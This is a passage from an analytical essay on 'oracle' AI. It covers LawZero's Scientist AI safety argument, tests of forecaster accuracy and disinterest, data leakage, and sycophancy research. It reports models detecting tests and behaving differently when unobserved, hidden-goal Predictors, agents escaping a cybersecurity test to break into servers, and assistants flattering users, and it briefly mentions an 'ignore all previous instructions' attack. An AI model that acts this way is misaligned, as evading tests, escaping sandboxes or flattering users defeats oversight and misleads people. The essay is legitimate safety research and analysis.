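To suggest how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological damage to 100 healthy users, which would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. Suppose that one Predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all of them would be

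(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

This is meant only to illustrate scale. The theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is defined as the actual fraction of Predictors that show the whole pattern, whatever causes it.

If one Predictor in 100 has a blind spot for gradual manipulation, and that blind spot causes all 10,000 errors, then one Predictor in 100 is dangerous. A single flaw may therefore be enough to cause harm that seems to need thousands of coordinated mistakes. Neural networks often make related errors for a common reason. Flattery in chat assistants, for example, is one general tendency that shows up in many conversations.

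An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

fraction dangerous ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how much training favours dangerous Predictors by accident, K_μ measures any bias in the random starting settings, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. Here d is the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. Since d is roughly the number of possible questions, Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to outweigh everything else.

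In the simplest version, a Predictor's errors are spread evenly over all directions. If 10 of 1,000 directions matter for harm, on average 1% of the squared error falls in those 10. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% falls there is less than 10⁻³¹. But Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie in the directions where Predictors vary most, as they would with a common blind spot.

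### What the proofs assume

The main mathematical results depend on the following conditions.

| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | The paper's definitions of the prior, the past and the dataset |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | The Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Training never multiplies the dangerous fraction in a band by more than C_bad |
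| Dangerous Predictors are exponentially rare within a band | Harmful error patterns become rarer as the number of directions grows |
| The guarded system is safe in the limit | The Predictor converges, and the exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail |

All the accuracy claims apply in the limit of enough data and computing power. They include no estimate of how much is enough, or of how accurate a Predictor would be after a realistic amount of training.

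Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost always predict badly, so nobody could estimate what fraction of accurate Predictors is dangerous by sampling networks at random. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band could prove that a proposed value of R_shell is too low, but failing to find any would not prove that the value is right.

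The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that some chemical is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor could let through advice that kills people, and that Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question.

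In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible for the training target, because the same honest posterior serves both. There is still a trade-off between usefulness and safety, because a stricter guardrail withholds more correct answers.

The guarantee covers hidden goals in a single Predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models. Many of those models act as agents, so the theorem would not show that a model combined with the guardrail is safe. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact, which would include the earlier case of two rival oracles whose forecasts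 confirm each other.

### Objections and the authors' replies

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, so a capable system might try to gain resources or make the world more predictable to improve its score. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing the Predictor does after release can improve its score, because the dataset is fixed. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-term plans harder.

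This removes the reward for influencing events, but Rubi and Johannes's argument still partly applies, since a Predictor that exploits its influence may fit the records as well as one that ignores it. In principle, the training error distinguishes the two, because only the honest posterior has zero error on every question, including questions about future harm. But real training will stop before the error reaches zero, so the case against hidden goals then depends on dangerous Predictors being rare and on training not favouring them.

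Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to favour dangerous Predictors by accident, because the training signals would have to contain information about which Predictors are dangerous, and the developers never provide it. This argument is persuasive for an elaborate plot unrelated to anything the Predictor learns, but weaker for a simple tendency that could come from the data, such as underestimating slow harms. If most records describe harm that followed quickly, a partly trained Predictor might learn that tendency without any reward for causing harm.

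The posterior itself might also favour a sinister explanation of the data, such as a hidden malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that representing such an agent doesn't turn the Predictor into one. If the explanation is well supported, it should appear among the Explainer's hypotheses and raise the estimated risk, which would make the guardrail more cautious. They acknowledge that a network could still hold knowledge it can't express in words, and that the Explainer would not reveal this knowledge.

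The Predictor might also treat "X is true" as meaning "people say X", because it will rarely see established facts outside science and mathematics. Requiring it to consider the truth of each claim as a possible explanation is supposed to prevent this, because it then has to estimate that truth separately, even in subjects where all the evidence is testimony. Bengio and colleagues call this a premise to test. One could test it by comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X" across many subjects.

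Moral questions are harder still. The data can record, as a fact everyone can agree on, that a particular person said torture is wrong. But the paper does not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth, if moral truth exists. LawZero adds that the Predictor could estimate whether an action violates a particular principle without caring about the principle.

Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold run experiments, search for information and use tools under rules that people can inspect. This addresses another possible objection, that a useful system has to do these things, so a pure Predictor couldn't compete with agents. The Predictor would receive the Scaffold's results as evidence, and any learned component that selects tools would have to do so only to reduce prediction error. This could make the system much more capable, but they leave its safety to later work.

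LawZero also expects contextualization to weaken attacks such as "ignore all previous instructions", because the system would read the instruction as a record that somebody wrote it. LawZero says this needs more study, and Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantee.

### Using ordinary language models as predictors

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and co-authors instead treat a language model as a predictor of text and look for conditions under which the most likely text would be useful. For example, a user might give the model the opening of a research paper from a world in which careful people had spent years on the problem, and let it write the rest. This approach needs no new kind of training data. Its main danger is that the most likely author of a brilliant future paper might be another AI system, possibly a hostile one. An accurate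 prediction would then reproduce what that system would write.

Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, so an author's motives matter mainly as evidence about the author's reliability. A probability also leaves much less room for a hidden message than a whole paper does. However, developers need contextualization and a new training method, and somebody has to propose a statement before the Predictor can estimate its probability.

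Existing language models have some of the consistency that LawZero wants to train. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' estimates followed the law of total probability. Each problem gave a model a few records, such as the past accuracy of a news source that had reported a claim. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it wasn't.

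On 90 problems, the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from those implied by their other estimates by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Answers from the least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, differed by 0.37 log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings and found that four of the seven models had inconsistencies that rewording didn't remove. The problems with the largest inconsistencies also tended to have the least accurate answers, so operators could use the check to flag doubtful answers before they know the correct ones.

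But a model can be consistent and still inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from its own reasoning by 0.08 log-odds on average and from the true probability by 0.34. The experiment also can't show whether a model is disinterested, since a model could slant all its estimates in the same direction and remain consistent.

### What LawZero has trained and tested

A search found no results published by late November 2026 from a trained Predictor, Explainer or contextualization program, though LawZero may have internal results. In July, LawZero (2026) said that computing resources donated by NVIDIA would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

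Its publication list does include an experiment on existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a text, the researchers disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by switching off part of that activity (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which method they had used. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two methods apart.

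Developers have used dropout during training, and the researchers raise the possibility that a model that recognises it could tell when it is in training. This would matter for Scientist AI if a Predictor with hidden goals could use such a signal to answer honestly during training and differently after release.

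## Testing whether an oracle is accurate and disinterested

Before releasing an oracle, its developers would have to show that its answers are accurate and that nothing in it favours one outcome over another. Neither property implies the other. In the bank example, published forecasts of 10% and 90% both turn out accurate, so an oracle that always chose the ruinous forecast would score as well as one that always chose the harmless one. A program that gives the same answer to every question is useless as a forecaster, but it has no stake in events, and Bengio and colleagues point out that it satisfies their definition of consequence-invariance.

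### Calibration

An oracle is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Suppose testers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 40 of them is yes. One oracle gives yes a probability of 40% every time. Another gives it 70% on 50 of the questions, where the answer is yes 35 times, and 10% on the other 50, where the answer is yes 5 times. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score is therefore better, at 0.15 compared with 0.24 for the first (lower is better).

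A small sample gives only a rough measure of accuracy. Even if 70% were exactly the right probability for each of those 50 questions, the number of yes answers would fall anywhere between 29 and 41 about 95% of the time. The problem is much worse for the small probabilities that a guardrail depends on. If an oracle puts the risk of some harm at one in 10,000 when the real risk is ten times that, or one in 1,000, there is still a 37% chance that testers would see no harm in 1,000 such cases and so find no sign of the error.

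Choosing the highest-scoring of several oracles can also go wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a test of questions about American politics, many of which depend on one evenly matched election. A forecaster that assumes one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score. A proper scoring rule still gives the honest forecaster the best score on average, but the top-ranked forecaster will probably be one that guessed the winner correctly and answered as if it were certain.

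### How answers leak into tests on past events

The cleanest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, seal the forecasts so they can't affect the outcomes, and wait. That can take months or years, so developers usually test on past events and try to withhold information that appeared after the question's date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways this fails.

If a test uses only questions whose answers are already known, that fact can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if testers in 2024 already know whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset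 by Halawi and co-authors had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and co-authors were trivial for similar reasons.

Questions that developers write from old news articles have a related flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

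A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff as guidance for users, and the model may know about some later events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November. They caution that it might have guessed the date from earlier press reports. Telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a chosen date doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent.

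Web search creates a larger leak. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and searched for pages dated before each question opened. A language model rated how much each page revealed about later events. The model's ratings matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
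|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or better | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some of the pages had changed since their publication date. A database of missile tests from 2017, for example, included launches up to 2023. Other articles were old, but a sidebar linked to recent news. A page could also reveal the answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed that there had not been one by 2024.

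El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect scores by giving an open model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer, its score was 0.108, so leaks alone could make a forecaster with almost no skill look excellent.

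Newer search tools have the same weakness. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of three search providers. Exa's filter let through every undated result, and 61% of the results had no date. Serper's still returned 12% of results dated after the cutoff, and Tavily's results had no dates, so nobody could check them. Using filtered results from Exa, a Gemini model scored 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market scored with leak-free evidence. With evidence collected before the outcomes were known, the models did worse than the market, and the differences between three of them were not significant.

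Official statistics can also leak later information into tests of past forecasts, because agencies revise them. A system that combines language models with a search over possible programs appeared to improve forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced the improvement to revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

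To keep the outcome from leaking into search results, *ForecastGym* saves the results before the outcome is known and replays them to each model. The training data of a model trained after the event may still contain the outcome, so a saved question is useful only for models trained before the event. Anyone testing an oracle therefore needs a constant supply of new questions and has to treat high scores on old ones with suspicion.

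### Consistency checks for questions without known answers

Testers can check whether an oracle's forecasts agree with each other, even when no test on past events can show whether the forecasts are right, as with a forecast for 2035. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the example of asking whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and separately whether they will hold half or fewer. Exactly one of these must be true, so the two probabilities must sum to one. Similarly, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year must not be lower than the forecast for an earlier year.

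Breaking these rules has a price in money. Suppose an oracle gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, and buys bets at those prices. A trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, an earlier paper with the same first author as the one on leakage, measure inconsistency by a guaranteed profit of this kind. They use a more elaborate market, in which forecasts a for an event and b for its opposite give a profit of

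V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is zero when the forecasts a and b sum to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, which is the paper's threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off in total, but their V is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits a guardrail, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of disaster matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

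In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. Current models do better on simple checks. In the experiment on seven models described earlier, Potash found that almost all passed checks that a set of probabilities summed to one. Failures appeared when a model had to reason through something it hadn't been told, such as whether a news source was careful.

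Other recent results are less reassuring. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether Qwen3.8-27B gave consistent probabilities to statements and their opposites. The consistency violation was 0.122 when the model stated its probability in words, and 0.293 when the probability was taken from its weighting of the first output token (a word or piece of a word). A specialised model called Jev had a violation of 0.064. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether forecasts moved in the right direction as a dose increased, and five models got this wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked for forecasts about stock returns and found that irrelevant details in the question could increase the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecasts tenfold.

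If an oracle's answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted in Potash's experiment, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the one implied by its other estimates. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was more accurate on average. An operator who always used the implied answer would therefore get better results from Gemini but worse results from Claude.

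An oracle can also easily be consistent without being accurate. As Paleka and colleagues note, one that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites. Across the models they tested, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

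*Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which training made models more consistent. This is useful, but testers learn less from a check once developers have trained a model to pass it. LawZero's training would penalise this kind of inconsistency, so its Predictor should do well on consistency checks even if its probabilities are wrong. Testers would learn more from consistency rules that the training didn't cover. They could also use the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues built from questions resolving by 2028, when the outcomes will show how well consistency predicted accuracy.

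### Why a good record is weak evidence of disinterest

One test for disinterest is to swap two outcomes and see whether the forecast swaps too. Suppose a published forecast will influence which of two firms wins a contract, and the records give no reason to expect either to win. If the oracle gives one firm a higher chance, testers can exchange the firms' names throughout the records and run the forecast again. A disinterested oracle should now give the other name the higher chance, whereas an oracle that prefers one firm might still favour the same name.

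Real firms are never so alike. If an oracle favours one, testers have to show that nothing in the evidence justifies it. They can't do that if the oracle draws on knowledge they lack. The formal definition of consequence-invariance, which relies on similar swaps, is no easier to test. To prove a violation, testers would have to find a genuine symmetry in the world that affects the outcome in question. They could invent two identical firms, but the oracle might detect that the firms are fictional and therefore that it is being tested.

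A model that recognises tests can pass them however it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model slants one answer in ten when it believes that nobody is checking, and recognises 995 of 1,000 tests. It could be caught only on the other five, so it would pass all 1,000 with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Testers who assumed that it recognised none of them would conclude that a model with this habit had essentially no chance of passing.

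Developers have already observed such recognition. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's reports that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, and that one model showed awareness of a grader in most long coding episodes at the start of its reinforcement learning. The paper also cites an OpenAI report on agents that escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into servers at the company Hugging Face while reasoning about how to satisfy the grader. Those systems were agents trained on rewards, which a disinterested predictor would not be, but they show that current models can represent that something is scoring them and act on it.

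The main experiment in the LawZero study by Fornasiere and colleagues examines dropout, which developers sometimes apply only during training. Careful wording of a test could not hide this signal. The revised version of the study covers eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and several questions of increasing difficulty.

As in the first version, every model could locate a strong enough disturbance, here with an accuracy of about 80% or more. The researchers also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. When it hadn't, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings at which the models could still answer easy questions, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for added noise. The disturbed models seldom said yes to other questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbance didn't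 simply push them towards saying yes.

Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbances grew stronger. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern, which suggests that these two models connected the disturbances with the meanings of "dropout" and "noise". Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples, but Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance.

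This result is still far from showing that an oracle would be deceptive. The researchers asked the models directly about the disturbance and did not test whether it caused any model to change its other answers. Many recent models also omit dropout, and a developer could do the same to remove this particular signal. But Olmo3.1-32B could already locate disturbances better than chance after its initial training on text, before any reinforcement learning, so a model may pick up such abilities without anyone rewarding them.

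The counterfactual oracle has an advantage here because it answers before the random draw. Testers could use the same method by sampling answers an oracle has already given to real users. They would still need a way to recognise an answer that is slanted but accurate.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If testers could compare an oracle's answers with what the network represents internally, they would not have to rely on its behaviour. Paul Christiano and two colleagues named the difficulty of doing so "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Suppose a model monitors a chemical plant, and its internal calculations represent the fact that a pressure gauge has jammed. When asked whether the tank is safe, the model might report what it represents internally or what a human inspector reading the gauge would say. Both methods give the same answer whenever the inspectors are right. If developers train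 the model on the inspectors' judgements, the second method fits the training data at least as well as the first. The answers differ only when the inspectors are wrong, which is when people most need the model's help.

The noise study contains a harmless example of such a gap. Olmo3.1-32B identified the disturbed sentence more than 95% of the time when forced to choose between two, but rarely reported a disturbance when asked about a single sentence. The researchers found that training on preferred answers had made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance. Its answers therefore understated what it could detect, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

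LawZero's design solves part of the problem by letting a user ask whether the tank is safe separately from whether an inspector would say so. Bengio and colleagues call the problem "not fully resolved" because the network may still contain knowledge that it can't put into words. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden process that steered answers would either show up in the explanations or have to produce the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

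That reply shifts the burden to the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, which is the claim that most needs testing.

### Searching for dangerous Predictors

The safety bound depends on the fraction of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, and on how much training can increase it. Bengio and colleagues propose a way to try to refute the claim that this fraction is small:

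1. Start many networks from different random settings and record the spread of their training errors.
2. Train many of them independently and record where their errors end up.
3. Divide the range of errors into narrow bands, and search for dangerous Predictors in each, especially in the bands where trained networks collect.

The claim is false if dangerous Predictors are common in some band. Finding a single one would not disprove it, because a determined search can turn up something very rare. Searchers would also have to estimate how common such Predictors are, and Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics for doing so. One method adds random noise to the training steps, so that training keeps moving among networks instead of settling on one.

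A search that finds nothing can't certify safety, partly because ruling out rare failures takes too many training runs. If developers train 300 Predictors independently and none is dangerous, they can say with 95% confidence that training produces a dangerous one less than about 1% of the time. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million training runs. At the scale of the leading models, even 300 would be far too expensive.

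The arithmetic also assumes that testers can recognise a dangerous Predictor, but the definition of one relies on the exact Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute. Testers would need a measurable substitute, such as how often the Predictor underrates the risk in scenarios that experts have already assessed. They would then face the earlier problems again, since the Predictor might recognise the scenarios, or might be wrong only where the experts are wrong too.

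Bengio and colleagues also suggest a less demanding way to check whether training accidentally favours dangerous Predictors. Testers would compare Predictors with similar training error to see whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its next adjustment, predict which ones fail the substitute test for danger. A strong link would suggest that training could drift towards dangerous Predictors, while a weak link would support the safety argument, but only for the kinds of danger that the substitute test detects.

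### What a release decision would need

Behaviour reveals little about disinterest, so the most direct evidence would come from the training records. An outside auditor could use them to check whether the developers followed the rules of consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues think developers could write a training objective that is consequence-invariant by definition, in which case the auditor could do part of this check by reading the code. The audit would establish that nobody rewarded the model for steering events. It could not rule out a preference that arose by accident, so the auditor would also need results from the search for dangerous Predictors.

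To test accuracy, the auditor would want sealed forecasts on new questions that resemble those users will ask, with questions about harm scored separately. Somebody must also decide what counts as harm and how much extra risk is acceptable. A lower risk limit makes the product safer if the claim holds, but more Predictors then count as dangerous, which makes the claim harder to defend. The auditor would also need evidence about the whole period of use, because small risks could add up even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

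None of the studies described here provides a standard or benchmark for disinterest. *OptimismBench* comes closest because it measures forecasting bias, but a model can be too optimistic just because its training text was. LawZero's research page reported no test of disinterest in late November 2026, and Bengio and colleagues don't specify what result would count as passing their proposed search. Before releasing an oracle, a developer would have to devise a test and persuade others that passing it was evidence of disinterest.

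## Question-answering systems in use and the oracle properties they lack

Millions of people already ask machines questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers, so one could reasonably argue that oracles are in wide use. Chat assistants answer questions on almost any subject, companies sell forecasts, and biologists look up predicted protein shapes. The table applies the four tests for a deployed oracle to these and similar systems.

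| System | Only answers | No incentive to steer | General, near the best models | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Partly, since it also searches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting system | Partly, since it also searches | Not established | Partly, since it gives only forecasts | Yes |
| Protein-structure model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
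| Language model that writes checked proofs | Depends on its tools | No, but the check makes this matter less | Yes, but only its proofs can be checked | Some |
| Safety classifier | Partly, since software acts on its verdict | Yes, if trained on fixed labels | No | Some |

None of them passes every test. The general systems fail or leave doubt on incentives, and the systems with sound incentives are narrow.

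### Chat assistants and the reward for approval

A chat assistant with its tools switched off can only produce text, and anyone can ask it about anything. It fails because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly fit a reward, r, to these choices so that

P(reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

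Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of giving A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's business. One answer points out a serious flaw in the plan, and another praises the user's loyalty. If readers choose the praise 55% of the time, its reward is higher by 0.20. With β at 0.1, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the praise 88% of the time after training. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a slight preference among readers can produce a strong tendency in the model.

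The reward formula doesn't include truth, which affects the reward only when readers recognise a true answer and prefer it. Bengio and colleagues point out that this training rewards an answer for its effect on the person who evaluates it. LawZero describes training a model to please as training it to "care" about the consequences of its answers, meaning only that the consequences influence the output.

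This incentive is narrower than the one in the stock-tip example because it favours changing a reader's opinion during one conversation rather than a share price over three months. It would become broader if developers also rewarded a model for bringing users back.

### How often assistants tell users what they want to hear

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts about what users had done or might do. They used a language model to classify the responses, then calculated how often a response endorsed the user's action, excluding responses that took no side.

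On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The study's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is apparently the average of 48%, 51% and 47%, which would make it a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

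The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The rates exclude neutral responses, so they look worse than what a user would typically see. The median model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts. A 47% endorsement rate therefore means that roughly one in ten of all responses endorsed the act, which is still a lot for acts of this kind.

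Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it in an eight-turn chat. They talked either to a model that affirmed their actions or to one that disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

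In another of the experiments, participants read the same reply, but some were told that a person had written it and others that an AI had. They trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much. Labelling an answer as machine-written would therefore be a weak protection.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They measured what people said they would do but didn't measure whether people later apologised. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer systems have replaced, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

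Cheng and colleagues tested finished products, so their study can't isolate the cause of sycophancy either. A model could also have learned to flatter by imitating human text. But participants rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, so a developer who used such ratings as a reward would train the model to affirm users. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened. The effect may be weaker when the raters are paid staff reading somebody else's conversation, since the answer doesn't flatter them.

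### Research assistants

A research assistant searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting product from FutureSearch that works in much the same way. The writer asked how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (additional model runs that each handle part of a task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7% and gave its reasons.

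Searching the web is a mild form of action. Reading a page changes almost nothing, but a web request can send information out of the system, and some links and forms trigger purchases or messages. A strictly read-only search tool would remove most of this risk. LawZero's Scaffold may search too, so searching alone does not necessarily disqualify a system as an oracle.

The incentive to win approval is a bigger problem. A research assistant normally runs on the same kind of model as a chat assistant, with the same training on approval, and a long report gives that model many more ways to influence a reader. It can choose which sources to cite and which objections to leave out. A reader who hasn't seen the 16 websites can't easily notice an omission, so a developer who rewards reports for seeming thorough may favor a convincing selection of evidence over a fair one.

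### Forecasting systems and their record against people

Forecasting systems come closest to what the early oracle papers described. They answer with a probability, which can be checked once the outcome is known. Most combine a general language model with a program that guides it through research. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that successful entrants in its autumn 2025 tournament averaged about 28 model calls per question and usually combined several forecasts.

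In the newest comparison with people, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
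| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is consistent with a tie or a small lead for either side. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

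The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, rests largely on the ForecastBench benchmark. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Newer systems answer different questions, so it adjusts for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

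ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't reliably beat the price either, so these questions are a poor test of skill for both people and machines.

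The questions in all these contests are mostly about what will happen, but people who want advice need to know what would happen if they did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people. They are testing forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which is impossible with a real event such as an election.

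### Do forecasting systems have an incentive to steer?

Accuracy doesn't show whether a forecasting system disregards the effects of its forecasts, because a system can be accurate by choosing among forecasts that help make themselves true. Its training is better evidence. Developers often train these systems on past events, which a new forecast can't influence. But the general models inside them have usually had approval training as well, and tuning the research program around a model doesn't remove the tendencies the model already has.

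The forecasts may also be starting to affect what they predict. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting was probably "already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some customers use Mantic's forecasts when they trade. If Mantic or a competitor later trains a model on outcomes in those markets, some of those outcomes will partly reflect its own forecasts.

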